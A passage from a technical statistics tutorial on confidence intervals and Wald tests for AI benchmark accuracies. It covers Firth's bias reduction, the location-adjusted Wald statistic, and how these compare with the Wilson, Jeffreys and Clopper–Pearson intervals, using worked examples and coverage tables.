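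Firth's method matters most in regression, where adding a constant to the data no longer works. For a model with one covariate, Hitchcock proposed in 1962 adding a quarter for three groups of observations and nothing for more than three. Adding a constant also makes the estimate depend on how the data are laid out. If an analyst stored the 47 pairs as separate rows and added half a success and half a failure to each, the estimated accuracy would fall from 85.1% to 67.6%.

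For a logistic regression with coefficients β, the penalised log-likelihood is

ℓ(β) + ½·log|XᵀW(β)X|

where each row of X holds one item's covariates and W(β) is a diagonal matrix containing each item's fitted variance, p(1 − p). Maximising it amounts to adding half an item's leverage to its successes and its full leverage to its total. Leverage measures how strongly an item's own outcome affects its fitted value. The leverages sum to the number of coefficients, so a model with five coefficients in effect gains five extra items, half of them right and half wrong, and a single accuracy gains one. Since the leverages depend on the fit, the software adjusts the data and refits until the estimates settle. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes the same adjustment for the Bradley–Terry model. R, SAS and Stata all offer Firth's correction, according to *Overlapped We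 Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026), a study of software for detecting infinite estimates.

### Finite estimates, closer to 50%

Infinite estimates can force an AI evaluation to drop models from its analysis, even when the data set is large. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of tool-calling language models, includes a logistic regression with a separate term for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had no harmful outcomes, so the estimates for their terms were infinite and the regression had to leave them out. The other 27 models supplied 174,928 observations.

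Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, give a sports example that closely resembles ranking language models by head-to-head comparisons. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games, including 17 played by the Philadelphia 76ers, who lost them all. The software reported the team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17, as −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97. As in the wine-tasting data, the estimate and standard error are actually infinite, and the Wald test gives no evidence of a difference. Firth's method gave finite estimates and standard errors for every team.

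Earlier researchers had noticed that the method always seemed to give finite estimates, and Kosmidis and Firth proved it. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't exceed zero. If any coefficient goes to infinity, the determinant |XᵀW(β)X| goes to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so the penalised log-likelihood can't have its maximum there. The proof requires that no covariate be an exact linear combination of the others (X has full rank). This requires at least as many items as coefficients, so the proof doesn't cover a probe trained on thousands of activations from a few hundred texts.

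Firth's method also provably shrinks the estimates. Its penalty term is largest when all the coefficients are zero, which gives every item a fitted probability of 50%. The method moves the fitted probabilities, as a set, closer to 50% than maximum likelihood does. The proof measures distance with the information matrix, so an individual coefficient can occasionally grow, although most get smaller.

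After ordinary logistic regression with an intercept, the average fitted probability equals the observed success rate. The shrinkage in Firth's method generally breaks this equality, which is a drawback for anyone who needs the fitted probabilities. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) uses FLIC, which changes only the intercept to restore the equality. For a single accuracy, the intercept is the only coefficient, so FLIC would undo the bias correction and bring back the infinite estimate at 47 out of 47.

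### Why a less biased estimate can give a worse test

Using a less biased estimate does not always bring the Wald statistic closer to a normal distribution. Di Caterina and Kosmidis compared the statistics based on the ordinary and half-count estimates of a single log-odds, with 8, 16 and 32 items and hypothesised log-odds of −2, −1 and 0 (accuracies of 12%, 27% and 50%). In most cases, the statistic based on the half-count estimate was further from normal. By symmetry, the same holds for accuracies of 88% and 73%.

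The reason is again that the standard error varies with the estimate. With 200 items and a true accuracy of 90%, the expected number of errors is 20. The table compares tests of that true accuracy on a lucky sample with 14 errors and an unlucky one with 26.

| Errors | Estimate used | Estimate minus true log-odds | Standard error | Wald statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Ordinary | +0.389 | 0.277 | +1.41 |
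| 26 | Ordinary | −0.296 | 0.210 | −1.41 |
| 14 | Half-count | +0.357 | 0.273 | +1.31 |
| 26 | Half-count | −0.312 | 0.209 | −1.49 |

The ordinary estimate is farther from the true value in the lucky sample, but its standard error is also larger by nearly the same proportion, so the two statistics are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. The half-count correction lowers both estimates and hardly changes the standard errors, so both statistics decrease and their midpoint is −0.09.

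When a single log-odds is tested at its true value, the bias of the estimate raises the mean of the Wald statistic by about (2p − 1)/(2√(np(1 − p))). The dependence between the estimate and its standard error lowers the mean by the same amount, so the two errors cancel to leading order. Bias reduction removes only the first error, so the mean becomes about −0.09 with 200 items at 90% accuracy and −0.48 with 50 items at 98%. Both errors are zero at 50% accuracy, so this shift can't explain any difference there.

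This exact cancellation occurs only in simple cases. In other models the two errors can have the same sign or very different sizes, and Di Caterina and Kosmidis conclude that bias reduction does not guarantee a better test in general. It can help a great deal when the bias is in a nuisance parameter that determines the standard error. The 2013 review by Kosmidis describes a model of petrol yields, fitted to 32 observations, in which maximum likelihood greatly overestimated the precision of the data. The coefficient estimates had almost no bias, but their standard errors were too small, and 95% Wald intervals covered the true value only about 87% of the time. Correcting the precision estimate restored nearly all of the missing coverage. A binomial count has no separate precision parameter to correct, because p determines both the mean and the variance.

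Another weakness of intervals built on the corrected log-odds is that they can never contain accuracies too close to 0% or 100%. The estimate and its standard error are always finite, so the interval can only extend so far for a given number of items. With 47 items, the highest possible upper endpoint is 99.94%, which comes from a perfect score. If the true accuracy were 99.95%, the nominal 95% interval would never contain it. Kosmidis and Firth point out that this problem occurs at every confidence level and that researchers have largely overlooked it.

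The effect is milder in less extreme cases. In 2009, Kosmidis computed exact results for a logistic regression on five groups of eight observations, with a true slope of 1.5. Firth's method reduced the bias of the slope estimate from 0.20 to 0.01 and its mean squared error from 0.37 to 0.27, but coverage of the 95% Wald interval fell from 97.2% to 94.2%. With four observations per group and a different formula linking the covariate to the probability, coverage fell from 95.5% to 88.0%. These comparisons somewhat favour maximum likelihood, because its figures exclude samples with infinite estimates.

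The corrected estimate clearly improves the test at a perfect score. In the earlier test of an 85% accuracy, the ordinary log-odds statistic fell to 0 at 47 right out of 47. With the half-count estimate, the statistic is 2.03 for 46 right and 1.96 for 47. It still falls slightly when the result improves, but it remains usable. Di Caterina and Kosmidis therefore keep the finite estimate as one possible starting point and correct the remaining shift in the statistic separately.

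## The location-adjusted Wald statistic, step by step

The average of a Wald statistic can differ from zero even when the hypothesis is true, and correcting only the estimate can make this worse. Di Caterina and Kosmidis therefore correct the statistic itself. They derive a formula for this average, evaluate it at the estimates and subtract the result from the statistic. For a single accuracy, this takes a few lines of algebra and gives an interval that can be computed on a pocket calculator.

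### The Wald statistic as an estimate

Let θ stand for all the parameters of a model and ψ for the one a researcher wants to test. The rest are nuisance parameters: the model needs them, but the test is not about them. The standard error of ψ̂ depends on the parameters, so it is a function, κ(θ). Di Caterina and Kosmidis define what they call the Wald transform:

T(θ; ψ₀) = (ψ − ψ₀) / κ(θ)

T(θ; ψ₀) is the distance between the true value and the hypothesised value, measured in standard errors. It is unknown, but inserting the maximum likelihood estimates gives T(θ̂; ψ₀), the ordinary Wald statistic t. So t is the maximum likelihood estimate of T. If the hypothesis is true, T is zero, and the mean of t is the bias of this estimate. Any method for reducing the bias of an estimate can therefore be applied to t.

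The derivation is easiest to follow with one parameter. A Taylor expansion around the true value gives

t − T ≈ (θ̂ − θ)·T′ + ½(θ̂ − θ)²·T″

where T′ is the slope of T and T″ its curvature. Over repeated samples, θ̂ − θ averages to the bias of the estimate, b, and its square averages to roughly the variance, which is one over the information, i. The mean error of t is therefore about b·T′ + ½·T″/i. With several parameters, the same argument gives

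B(θ; ψ₀) = b(θ)ᵀ∇T + ½·tr[i(θ)⁻¹ ∇∇ᵀT]

The vector b(θ) lists the leading bias of every estimate, and the gradient ∇T lists the slope of T in every parameter. Their product is the bias in T caused by bias in the estimates. The matrix i(θ)⁻¹ holds the variances and covariances of the estimates, and the Hessian ∇∇ᵀT holds the curvatures of T. The trace, tr, multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. This curvature term can be large even when every estimate is unbiased, because when T is curved, equal and opposite errors in an estimate change T by amounts that don't cancel.

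When the hypothesis is true, the formula becomes easier to interpret:

B = (bias of ψ̂)/κ − Cov(ψ̂, κ̂)/κ²

where κ̂ is the estimated standard error and Cov is the covariance. The statistic is too high on average if the estimate is too high, and too low if high estimates tend to come with large standard errors. These are the two errors that cancel for a single log-odds.

### Subtracting the estimated error

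The location-adjusted statistic is t* = t − B̂, where B̂ is an estimate of B. Di Caterina and Kosmidis consider computing B̂ either by refitting the model with ψ held at the hypothesised value or by using the estimates already available. They choose the second because it avoids the refit.

This choice has a consequence that the name "location adjustment" hides. At the available estimates, T is usually not zero, and B̂ then has a part proportional to t. The adjusted statistic always takes the form

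t* = (1 + r)·t − c

where r and c don't depend on the hypothesised value. Subtracting c moves the statistic, as the name suggests, but the factor 1 + r stretches or shrinks it. In one of their examples, a regression on 18 blood-clotting times, the adjustment is almost entirely a rescaling. The statistics for the four coefficients fall from 34.13 to 28.95, from −12.84 to −10.90, from −2.56 to −2.17 and from 0.520 to 0.441, so each shrinks by about 15%. The reason is that maximum likelihood underestimates the scatter in the data, which makes all the standard errors too small. Replacing that estimate of scatter with a standard, less biased one would have had nearly the same effect.

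Because t* is a linear function of the hypothesised value, computing it at two values is enough to find the ends of the 95% interval, where t* equals ±1.96. Di Caterina and Kosmidis instead compute t* at a grid of 20 values and interpolate.

The adjustment needs some extra matrix multiplication but no further model fitting. The number of operations grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, compared with the third power for the ordinary statistic, so the extra computation is trivial for a model with five coefficients and considerable for one with thousands. The R package *waldi*, which accompanies the paper, computes the adjusted statistics and intervals for logistic regression and related models. *Location-adjusted Wald statistic for scalar parameters* (Di Caterina and Kosmidis, 2017), a preprint of the same work, recommended that standard software print the adjusted statistic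 instead of the usual one.

### A single log-odds

With one accuracy p, the only parameter is its log-odds θ. Write w for √(np(1 − p)) and d for θ − θ₀. The standard error is 1/w, the Wald transform is T = d·w, and the leading bias of the estimate is (2p − 1)/(2w²). Differentiating T once and twice gives the two parts of B:

Bias term: [(2p − 1) − ½(2p − 1)²·d] / (2w)

Curvature term: [−(2p − 1) + (¼ − 2p(1 − p))·d] / (2w)

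The parts without d cancel. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the coefficients of d add up to −¼, which leaves

B = −d/(8w)

Evaluating this at the estimate and subtracting it from t gives

t* = t · [1 + 1/(8np̂(1 − p̂))]

So c is zero, and the adjustment only multiplies the statistic by the factor in brackets. On the log-odds scale, the adjusted interval has the same centre as the ordinary one, but its width is divided by that factor. When errors are rare, np̂(1 − p̂) is close to the number of errors, so the factor is about 1.13 with one error, 1.04 with three and 1.01 with ten, and the adjustment matters only when there are about five errors or fewer.

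A narrower interval sounds like a strange remedy for poor coverage, but the ordinary log-odds interval is too long on average. The algebra shows why. Let Z be the statistic behind the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at the hypothesised accuracy, p₀. Under the hypothesis, Z has a mean of exactly 0 and a variance of exactly 1. Expanding both versions of the Wald statistic in terms of Z gives

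t ≈ Z − Z³/(24np₀(1 − p₀))

t* ≈ Z − (Z³ − 3Z)/(24np₀(1 − p₀))

The ordinary statistic therefore varies too little, with a variance of about 1 − 1/(4np₀(1 − p₀)). The adjustment removes this leading error in the variance. With 32 items and a true accuracy of 50%, it raises the exact variance from 0.967 to 1.001. The adjustment was designed to correct the mean, and its correction of the variance here is not guaranteed by the general theory, though Di Caterina and Kosmidis remark that the correction often extends beyond the mean.

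The adjusted statistic also depends on where B is evaluated. At the hypothesised log-odds, d is zero, so B is zero and the adjusted statistic would equal the ordinary one. The two choices are equally good by the theory's standard, which is the order of the remaining error in the mean.

### Starting from the half-count estimate

The formula for t* breaks down when every item is right or every item is wrong, because the estimated log-odds is infinite. Di Caterina and Kosmidis therefore also adjust the statistic built on a bias-reduced estimate. Such an estimate has no leading bias, so only the curvature term remains:

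B̃ = ½·tr[i(θ)⁻¹ ∇∇ᵀT]

For a single accuracy, the bias-reduced estimate is the half-count log-odds. Write p̃ = (y + ½)/(n + 1), q̃ = 1 − p̃, θ̃ = log(p̃/q̃) and S = √(np̃q̃). The unadjusted statistic is S·(θ̃ − θ₀), and subtracting the curvature term gives

t̃* = S·(θ̃ − θ₀) − [(1 − 2p̃) + (¼ − 2p̃q̃)(θ̃ − θ₀)] / (2S)

Their paper prints a longer expression that simplifies to this one. To find the interval, set t̃* equal to ±z, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and multiply both sides by 2S. Since 2S² + 2p̃q̃ equals 2(n + 1)p̃q̃, the result is

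[2(n + 1)p̃q̃ − ¼]·(θ̃ − θ₀) + (2p̃ − 1) = ±2zS

Solving for θ₀ gives the limits:

θ̃ + [(2p̃ − 1) ∓ 2zS] / [2(n + 1)p̃q̃ − ¼]

The denominator is never less than ½, so the limits are finite for every count. Converting them back with p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) gives an interval for the accuracy.

For the invented reward model with 40 of 47 pairs right, p̃ is 0.844, θ̃ is 1.686 and S is 2.489. The denominator is 12.41. The term (2p̃ − 1) shifts the interval's centre up by 0.055, to 1.742, and the half-width is 0.787. The limits are 0.955 and 2.528 in log-odds, or 72.2% and 92.6% in accuracy.

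The ordinary estimate for the same data is 1.743, so the adjustment almost exactly reverses the half-count correction. It also removes the shift in the mean that bias reduction caused. With 50 items and a true accuracy of 98%, the exact mean of the half-count statistic is −0.45 before the adjustment and less than 0.01 after it.

The table compares 95% intervals for three scores on the 47-pair test, all computed on the log-odds scale and converted back.

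| Right out of 47 | Ordinary Wald | Adjusted, ordinary estimate | Adjusted, half-count estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71.9% to 92.7% | 72.2% to 92.6% | 72.2% to 92.6% |
| 46 | 86.4% to 99.7% | 88.8% to 99.6% | 88.4% to 99.6% |
| 47 | none | none | 89.9% to 99.99% |

With seven errors, the adjustment hardly matters. With one error, it raises the lower limit by about two percentage points. With no errors, only the half-count version of the three gives an interval. The adjustment raises that interval's upper limit from 99.94% to 99.993%, but the interval still excludes accuracies above that.

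### A better mean, with the same order of error

The mean of a Wald statistic under a true hypothesis is generally of order n^(−1/2), so it halves when the sample size quadruples. The adjustment reduces the mean to order n^(−3/2), so quadrupling the sample size divides it by eight. A single log-odds with the ordinary estimate is an exception, because the mean of its Wald statistic is already of order n^(−3/2) before the adjustment.

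A mean near zero does not make a distribution normal. Di Caterina and Kosmidis show this with n waiting times from an exponential distribution with mean e^(−θ). The estimate of θ is minus the log of the average waiting time, ȳ, and its standard error is 1/√n whatever the value of θ. The statistic for testing θ₀ and its adjusted version are

t = −√n·(log ȳ + θ₀)

t* = t − 1/(2√n)

Since the standard error is constant, the curvature term is zero and the adjustment is a pure shift. The probability that each statistic falls below z is then

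For t: Φ(z) − [(z² + 2)/6]·φ(z)/√n + smaller terms

For t*: Φ(z) − [(z² − 1)/6]·φ(z)/√n + smaller terms

where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ is its density. Both errors shrink like 1/√n, so the adjustment hasn't improved the order of the approximation. It has improved the constant. At z = 1.96, the leading error falls by about half. What remains comes from skewness, which no shift can change.

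With 25 waiting times, a two-sided 5% test should wrongly reject 2.5% of the time in each direction. The ordinary test's exact rates are 3.8% for values of t that are too high and 1.5% for values that are too low. The adjustment changes these to 3.2% and 2.0%. The total changes less, from 5.4% to 5.2%, because the shortfall in one direction already offset most of the excess in the other. The adjustment therefore improves one-sided limits more than two-sided intervals.

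For an accuracy close to 100%, skewness can be the bigger problem. In the example with 50 items and a true accuracy of 98%, the adjusted half-count statistic has a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 1.03, but its skewness is about −0.7. A perfect score gives its highest possible value, 1.09, and three errors give −2.01. The test therefore can't reject 98% as too low, and it wrongly rejects 98% as too high in 7.8% of samples. The unadjusted half-count test rejects in the same samples. The adjustment moves the mean by almost half a standard deviation, but there are so few plausible counts that none of the statistic's values happens to cross a threshold at the 5% level.

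### Correcting the spread as well

If the statistic also varies too much or too little, dividing t* by an estimate of its standard deviation should, in theory, bring the distribution closer to normal. Di Caterina derived a formula for the variance in a 2017 doctoral thesis, but in common models it can give extreme variances, or even negative ones, from which no standard deviation can be computed.

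Simulation gives a more stable estimate. In a parametric bootstrap, the researcher generates new data sets from the fitted model, computes t* for each and takes the variance of the results. Di Caterina and Kosmidis tried this on a study of reading accuracy in 44 children, some of them dyslexic. They used beta regression, a model for scores between 0 and 1 whose average and variability can both depend on the child's characteristics. The table shows the coverage of intervals for one coefficient, which measures how the effect of IQ differs between dyslexic and other children.

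| Statistic behind the interval | 90% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wald | 85.0% | 91.2% | 97.2% |
| Location-adjusted | 87.2% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Location- and scale-adjusted | 89.8% | 94.6% | 98.7% |

The location adjustment closes less than half of the gap at the 95% level, probably because the ordinary statistic's main problem is its spread. In simulations of the same model, Kosmidis (2018), in *Location-adjusted Wald statistics*, found that the ordinary statistic for this coefficient had a mean of −0.09 and a standard deviation of 1.15. A shift of 0.09 does little harm, but a spread 15% too large makes the test reject too often in both directions.

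The bootstrap correction makes the method much slower. A single p-value needs one batch of simulated data sets, but an interval needs a new batch for each hypothesised value on the grid. In the reading study, all the location-adjusted intervals took about 1.4 seconds on a laptop. A different bootstrap method, which estimates the quantiles of the adjusted statistic from 500 simulated data sets, took about 140 seconds.

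Rescaling doesn't correct skewness or heavy tails either, and these matter most for extreme results. For one coefficient in the blood-clotting regression, the fully adjusted test wrongly rejected 5.3% of the time at the 5% level, but 0.32% of the time at the 0.1% level, about three times as often as it should.

For a single accuracy, the count of correct answers has only n + 1 possible values, so a researcher can compute the exact variance of any of these statistics from the binomial formula, without a bootstrap.

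### Perfect scores and the Hauck–Donner effect

The adjustment delays but doesn't prevent the Hauck–Donner effect, in which the statistic falls as the evidence gets stronger. The table shows the test of 50% accuracy with 32 items again, with the adjusted half-count statistic added.

| Right out of 32 | Ordinary Wald | Adjusted, ordinary estimate | Adjusted, half-count estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
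| 28 | 3.640 | 3.770 | 3.764 |
| 29 | 3.741 | 3.913 | 3.902 |
| 30 | 3.708 | 3.955 | 3.936 |
| 31 | 3.380 | 3.816 | 3.762 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 2.921 |

Both adjusted statistics peak at 30 right answers instead of 29. For the version with the ordinary estimate, setting the slope to zero shows that the statistic turns when

(θ̂ − θ₀)·(2p̂ − 1) = 2·(8np̂q̂ + 1)/(8np̂q̂ − 1)

where q̂ = 1 − p̂. Without the adjustment, the right-hand side would be 2. With 32 items, the turning point moves from an accuracy of 91.7% to 93.2%. With 300 items it moves only to 91.8%, because the adjustment itself fades as the data accumulate. The cause of the effect is still there, since the adjusted statistics also use a standard error computed at the estimate.

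The zero in the last row of the "ordinary estimate" column is a convention and doesn't come from the formula. As the observed accuracy approaches 100%, the factor 1 + 1/(8np̂q̂) grows so fast that t* goes to infinity. If we followed the formula literally, a perfect score would make the adjusted test reject every hypothesised accuracy, including 99.9%, whereas the ordinary test rejects none. Di Caterina and Kosmidis set both statistics to zero for scores of 0% and 100% so that they can compare the rest of the two distributions.

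That is reasonable for a comparison, but it can strongly affect reported coverage. With 47 items and a true accuracy of 95%, coverage is nine percentage points higher if perfect scores count as containing the true value than if they count as misses. Anyone who compares coverage figures for this version of the statistic needs to know which rule produced them.

The half-count version needs no convention. For a perfect score it equals 2.921, which is enough to reject random guessing at the 5% level. But this is lower than its value for 28 of 32 right answers, and it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0035, whereas the probability of guessing all 32 correctly is 1 in 4.3 billion. A researcher can therefore use the half-count version to decide whether a system beats chance, but not to rank systems by the strength of the evidence.

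### The result still depends on the scale

Di Caterina and Kosmidis end their paper with a warning that the adjusted statistics, like the ordinary ones, depend on the scale of the parameter. Applying their formula directly to the accuracy shows how much. The observed accuracy is unbiased, so the bias term is zero, but its standard error gets smaller as the accuracy approaches 100%, so the curvature term is not. The shift is

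c = (2p̂ − 1) / (2√(np̂(1 − p̂)))

and there is also a small change of scale. For 40 right out of 47, c is 0.14.

| Quantity, for 40 right out of 47 | Accuracy scale | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statistic against 74% | 2.14 | 1.70 |
| Adjusted statistic against 74% | 1.91 | 1.74 |
| Ordinary 95% interval | 74.9% to 95.3% | 71.9% to 92.7% |
| Adjusted 95% interval | 73.7% to 94.9% | 72.2% to 92.6% |

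Before the adjustment, the data rule out an accuracy of 74% on one scale but not the other. After the adjustment, they don't rule it out on either scale. The gap between the statistics falls from 0.44 to 0.17, and the gap between the lower limits falls from 3.0 points to 1.5. Most of the change is on the accuracy scale, where the ordinary statistic was worse. The upper limits remain more than two points apart.

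The adjustment can't make up for an unsuitable scale. With 46 right out of 47, the adjusted interval on the accuracy scale runs from 89.8% to 102.7%. Its lower limit is more sensible than the ordinary interval's 93.7%, but its upper limit is even further above 100%. The log-odds scale is better for scores near the top of the range, and a researcher should choose it before seeing which scale gives the more favorable limit.

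Larsen and Jupp (2003), in *Parametrization-invariant Wald tests*, use geometry to construct versions of the Wald statistic that give the same answer on every scale, along with corrections that bring their distributions closer to the large-sample ones. The likelihood ratio test and the test behind the Wilson interval are also unaffected by the choice of scale. For a single accuracy, neither of these two tests requires refitting, because the hypothesis fixes the only parameter. The location-adjusted statistic therefore has a speed advantage only when nuisance parameters must be estimated again for every hypothesis.

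## What the adjustment changes for a single accuracy figure

For a single accuracy, the location-adjusted interval is almost the same as the Wilson interval unless the score is perfect or close to it. After a perfect score, the Wilson interval is better. Both are far better than the ordinary Wald interval on the accuracy scale, but most of that improvement comes from using a different scale and handling perfect scores sensibly, and little comes from the location adjustment itself.

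### The competing intervals

Five of the many intervals proposed for a binomial proportion come up regularly in AI evaluation. As before, y is the number of right answers out of n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

- The Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at the hypothesised accuracy, has the limits [y + z²/2 ± z·√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²).
- The Agresti–Coull interval adds two successes and two failures to the data, then applies the Wald formula on the accuracy scale.
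- The uniform-prior Bayesian interval treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. It takes the middle 95% of the resulting posterior, a beta distribution with parameters y + 1 and n − y + 1.
- The Jeffreys interval does the same with Jeffreys' prior, so the parameters are y + ½ and n − y + ½.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval leaves out an accuracy only if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%.

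The Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals are closely related. The midpoint of the Wilson interval is (y + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), and Agresti and Coull rounded the constants to 2 and 4 to get a formula simple enough for introductory courses.

The table gives all five for three scores, along with the two Wald intervals and the location-adjusted interval built on the half-count estimate.

| 95% interval | 180 right of 200 | 49 right of 50 | 50 right of 50 |
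|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, accuracy scale | 85.8% to 94.2% | 94.1% to 101.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wald, log-odds scale | 85.0% to 93.5% | 87.1% to 99.7% | none |
| Location-adjusted | 85.0% to 93.4% | 89.0% to 99.6% | 90.5% to 99.99% |
| Wilson | 85.1% to 93.4% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 85.0% to 93.5% | 88.3% to 100.6% | 91.3% to 101.3% |
| Uniform prior | 85.1% to 93.4% | 89.6% to 99.5% | 93.0% to 99.95% |
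| Jeffreys | 85.3% to 93.6% | 91.0% to 99.8% | 95.1% to 99.999% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 85.0% to 93.8% | 89.4% to 99.9% | 92.9% to 100% |

With 20 errors in 200 items, the choice of interval hardly matters. Even the Wald interval on the accuracy scale has a lower limit less than one percentage point above the others. The lower limits of the Wilson and adjusted intervals differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and rounding makes that difference look larger.

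With one error in 50 items, the accuracy-scale Wald interval has a lower limit of 94.1%, well above the others, which range from 87.1% to 91.0%. The Wilson and adjusted limits differ by half a percentage point.

### Perfect scores

The intervals disagree most after a perfect score. One test of a lower limit is how often a system with exactly that accuracy would get all 50 items right. For a 95% interval with equal tails, this should happen about 2.5% of the time. The rate is 2.5% for the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson limits and 2.7% for the uniform prior. It is 8.2% at the Jeffreys limit, so that limit is too optimistic. At the adjusted interval's limit of 90.5%, it is only 0.7%, so the adjusted interval is more cautious than necessary.

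That caution means more items are needed, which matters when items are expensive. Suppose a developer wants to show that a classifier's accuracy is at least 99%, and the classifier makes no errors. The lower limit reaches 99% after 368 items with the Clopper–Pearson interval, 381 with the Wilson interval and 526 with the adjusted interval.

The uniform-prior and Jeffreys intervals leave out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end, so they exclude an accuracy of exactly 100%, as the adjusted interval does. A common convention sets the upper limit of the Jeffreys interval to 100% after a perfect score, and an evaluator could sensibly do the same with the adjusted interval. This would not change the lower limit.

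### How much the adjustment itself contributes

The first three rows of the table show the effects of the change of scale and the adjustment separately. For 180 correct answers out of 200, moving to the log-odds scale lowers the Wald interval's lower limit by 0.83 points, and the adjustment then raises it by 0.04 points. For 49 out of 50, the change of scale lowers the limit by seven points, which is too much, and the adjustment raises it by about two. For 50 out of 50, the interval exists only because the half-count estimate is finite.

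With the ordinary estimate, the adjustment factor of 1 + 1/(8np̂(1 − p̂)) narrows the interval by less than 1% once np̂(1 − p̂) exceeds 12.5. At an accuracy of 90%, reaching that threshold takes 139 items. The 95% interval then extends about five percentage points either side of the estimate, so the adjustment moves each end by about 0.05 points. At an accuracy of 99%, reaching the threshold takes 1,263 items.

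The close agreement with the Wilson interval follows from the expansions given earlier. The ordinary log-odds statistic differs from the Wilson interval's statistic, Z, by a multiple of Z³, and the adjusted statistic differs from Z by the same multiple of Z³ − 3Z. At the 95% level, where Z is 1.96, the adjustment removes more than three quarters of the difference. At the 99% level, where Z is 2.58, it removes slightly less than half. It would remove all of the difference at Z = √3, or about 1.73, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 92%. The near-match at 95% is therefore partly a coincidence, because the level most people use happens to be close to 92%.

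The earlier example of 300 items and a true accuracy of 99% shows what this means for coverage.

| 95% interval | Error counts whose interval contains 99% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, accuracy scale | 2 to 8 | 79.9% |
| Jeffreys | 1 to 6 | 91.8% |
| Location-adjusted, Wilson, Agresti–Coull, uniform prior | 0 to 6 | 96.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 7 | 98.9% |

Four of the methods have identical coverage because their limits, though slightly different, fall on the same side of the true accuracy, 99%, for every count. The Jeffreys interval has lower coverage because its lower limit after a perfect score is 99.2%, just above the true accuracy. When the other four intervals miss the true accuracy, they lie entirely below it, so they never overstate it in this example.

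### The comparison with Agresti–Coull

Di Caterina and Kosmidis recommend the adjusted interval, converted back to the accuracy scale, for routine use with a binomial proportion or its log-odds. They base this on a comparison with the Agresti–Coull interval in their supplementary material, where they report that the adjusted interval has competitive coverage, is shorter on average for most true proportions and can't extend beyond 0% or 100%.

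Direct calculation with 15 items fits the claim about length. With one error, the adjusted interval is 29.7 percentage points long and the Agresti–Coull interval is 32.8. The adjusted interval is also shorter with two, three or four errors, but with seven it is slightly longer, at 45.3 points compared with 44.9. By symmetry, the lengths stay the same if the numbers of right and wrong answers are swapped.

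But the Agresti–Coull interval is easy to beat on length. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, compared the expected lengths of the main alternatives to the Wald interval and found that the Agresti–Coull interval is always the longest. The others, including the Wilson interval, were about equally long. The Wilson interval would be a harder test, and the worked scores above suggest that the adjusted interval would be about as long as the Wilson interval on most data and longer after perfect scores.

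The Agresti–Coull interval is longer, but its coverage never drops below 92% at any true proportion when there are more than ten items, which is not true of the Wilson or adjusted interval.

### Simulations of AI evaluations

Two groups of simulations have tested the standard intervals on data designed to resemble AI evaluations. Neither included the location-adjusted interval.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). With 100 items, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This is close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull calculated for the same setting in 1998, so the result mainly confirms earlier theory. Bowyer and colleagues also found that another method could achieve the same actual coverage as the Wald interval with a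 shorter interval. They recommend the Wilson interval or the uniform-prior interval.

The design slightly favours the uniform-prior interval. When true accuracies come from the prior distribution, a 95% Bayesian interval has average coverage of exactly 95% at any sample size. Real systems don't have uniformly distributed accuracies, especially after their developers have spent months improving them.

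Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, instead used twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, half of them at least 70%. Arawjo generated 2,000 data sets for each combination of pass rate and sample size, with sample sizes of up to 100 items.

| 95% interval | Mean coverage, 15 items | Mean coverage, 100 items | Mean over all sizes | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
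| Wald, accuracy scale | 69.1% | 91.3% | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 89.0% |

The Wald interval's worst coverage, 16.6%, is close to the value of about 18% that the binomial formula gives for ten items and a pass rate of 2%. In that setting, all ten answers are wrong 82% of the time, and the interval is then the single point 0%, which excludes the true pass rate.

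The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, did no better than the Wald interval. After a perfect score, every new sample is also perfect, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. With less extreme scores, the bootstrap approximates the same distribution as the Wald formula, centred on the same estimate. In tests on text classifiers, Anglin improved the bootstrap's coverage by adding at least one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling, which is the same idea as the Agresti–Coull interval.

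Arawjo ranked methods partly by an interval score, which adds an interval's length to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. The Jeffreys interval had the best score, 0.239, while the Wilson interval scored 0.244 and the Wald interval 0.441. Arawjo still recommends the Wilson interval, because the Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and most of the other recommended methods are frequentist. The Jeffreys and Wilson scores are too close for that choice to matter much.

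The same study drew small random samples from the results of real models on large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true accuracy. The Wald interval did less badly on these samples, with average coverage of 84.9% on 15 items and 94.9% on 100, compared with 96.1% and 96.2% for the Wilson interval. The Wald interval probably did better here because fewer of the real scores were close to 0% or 100%.

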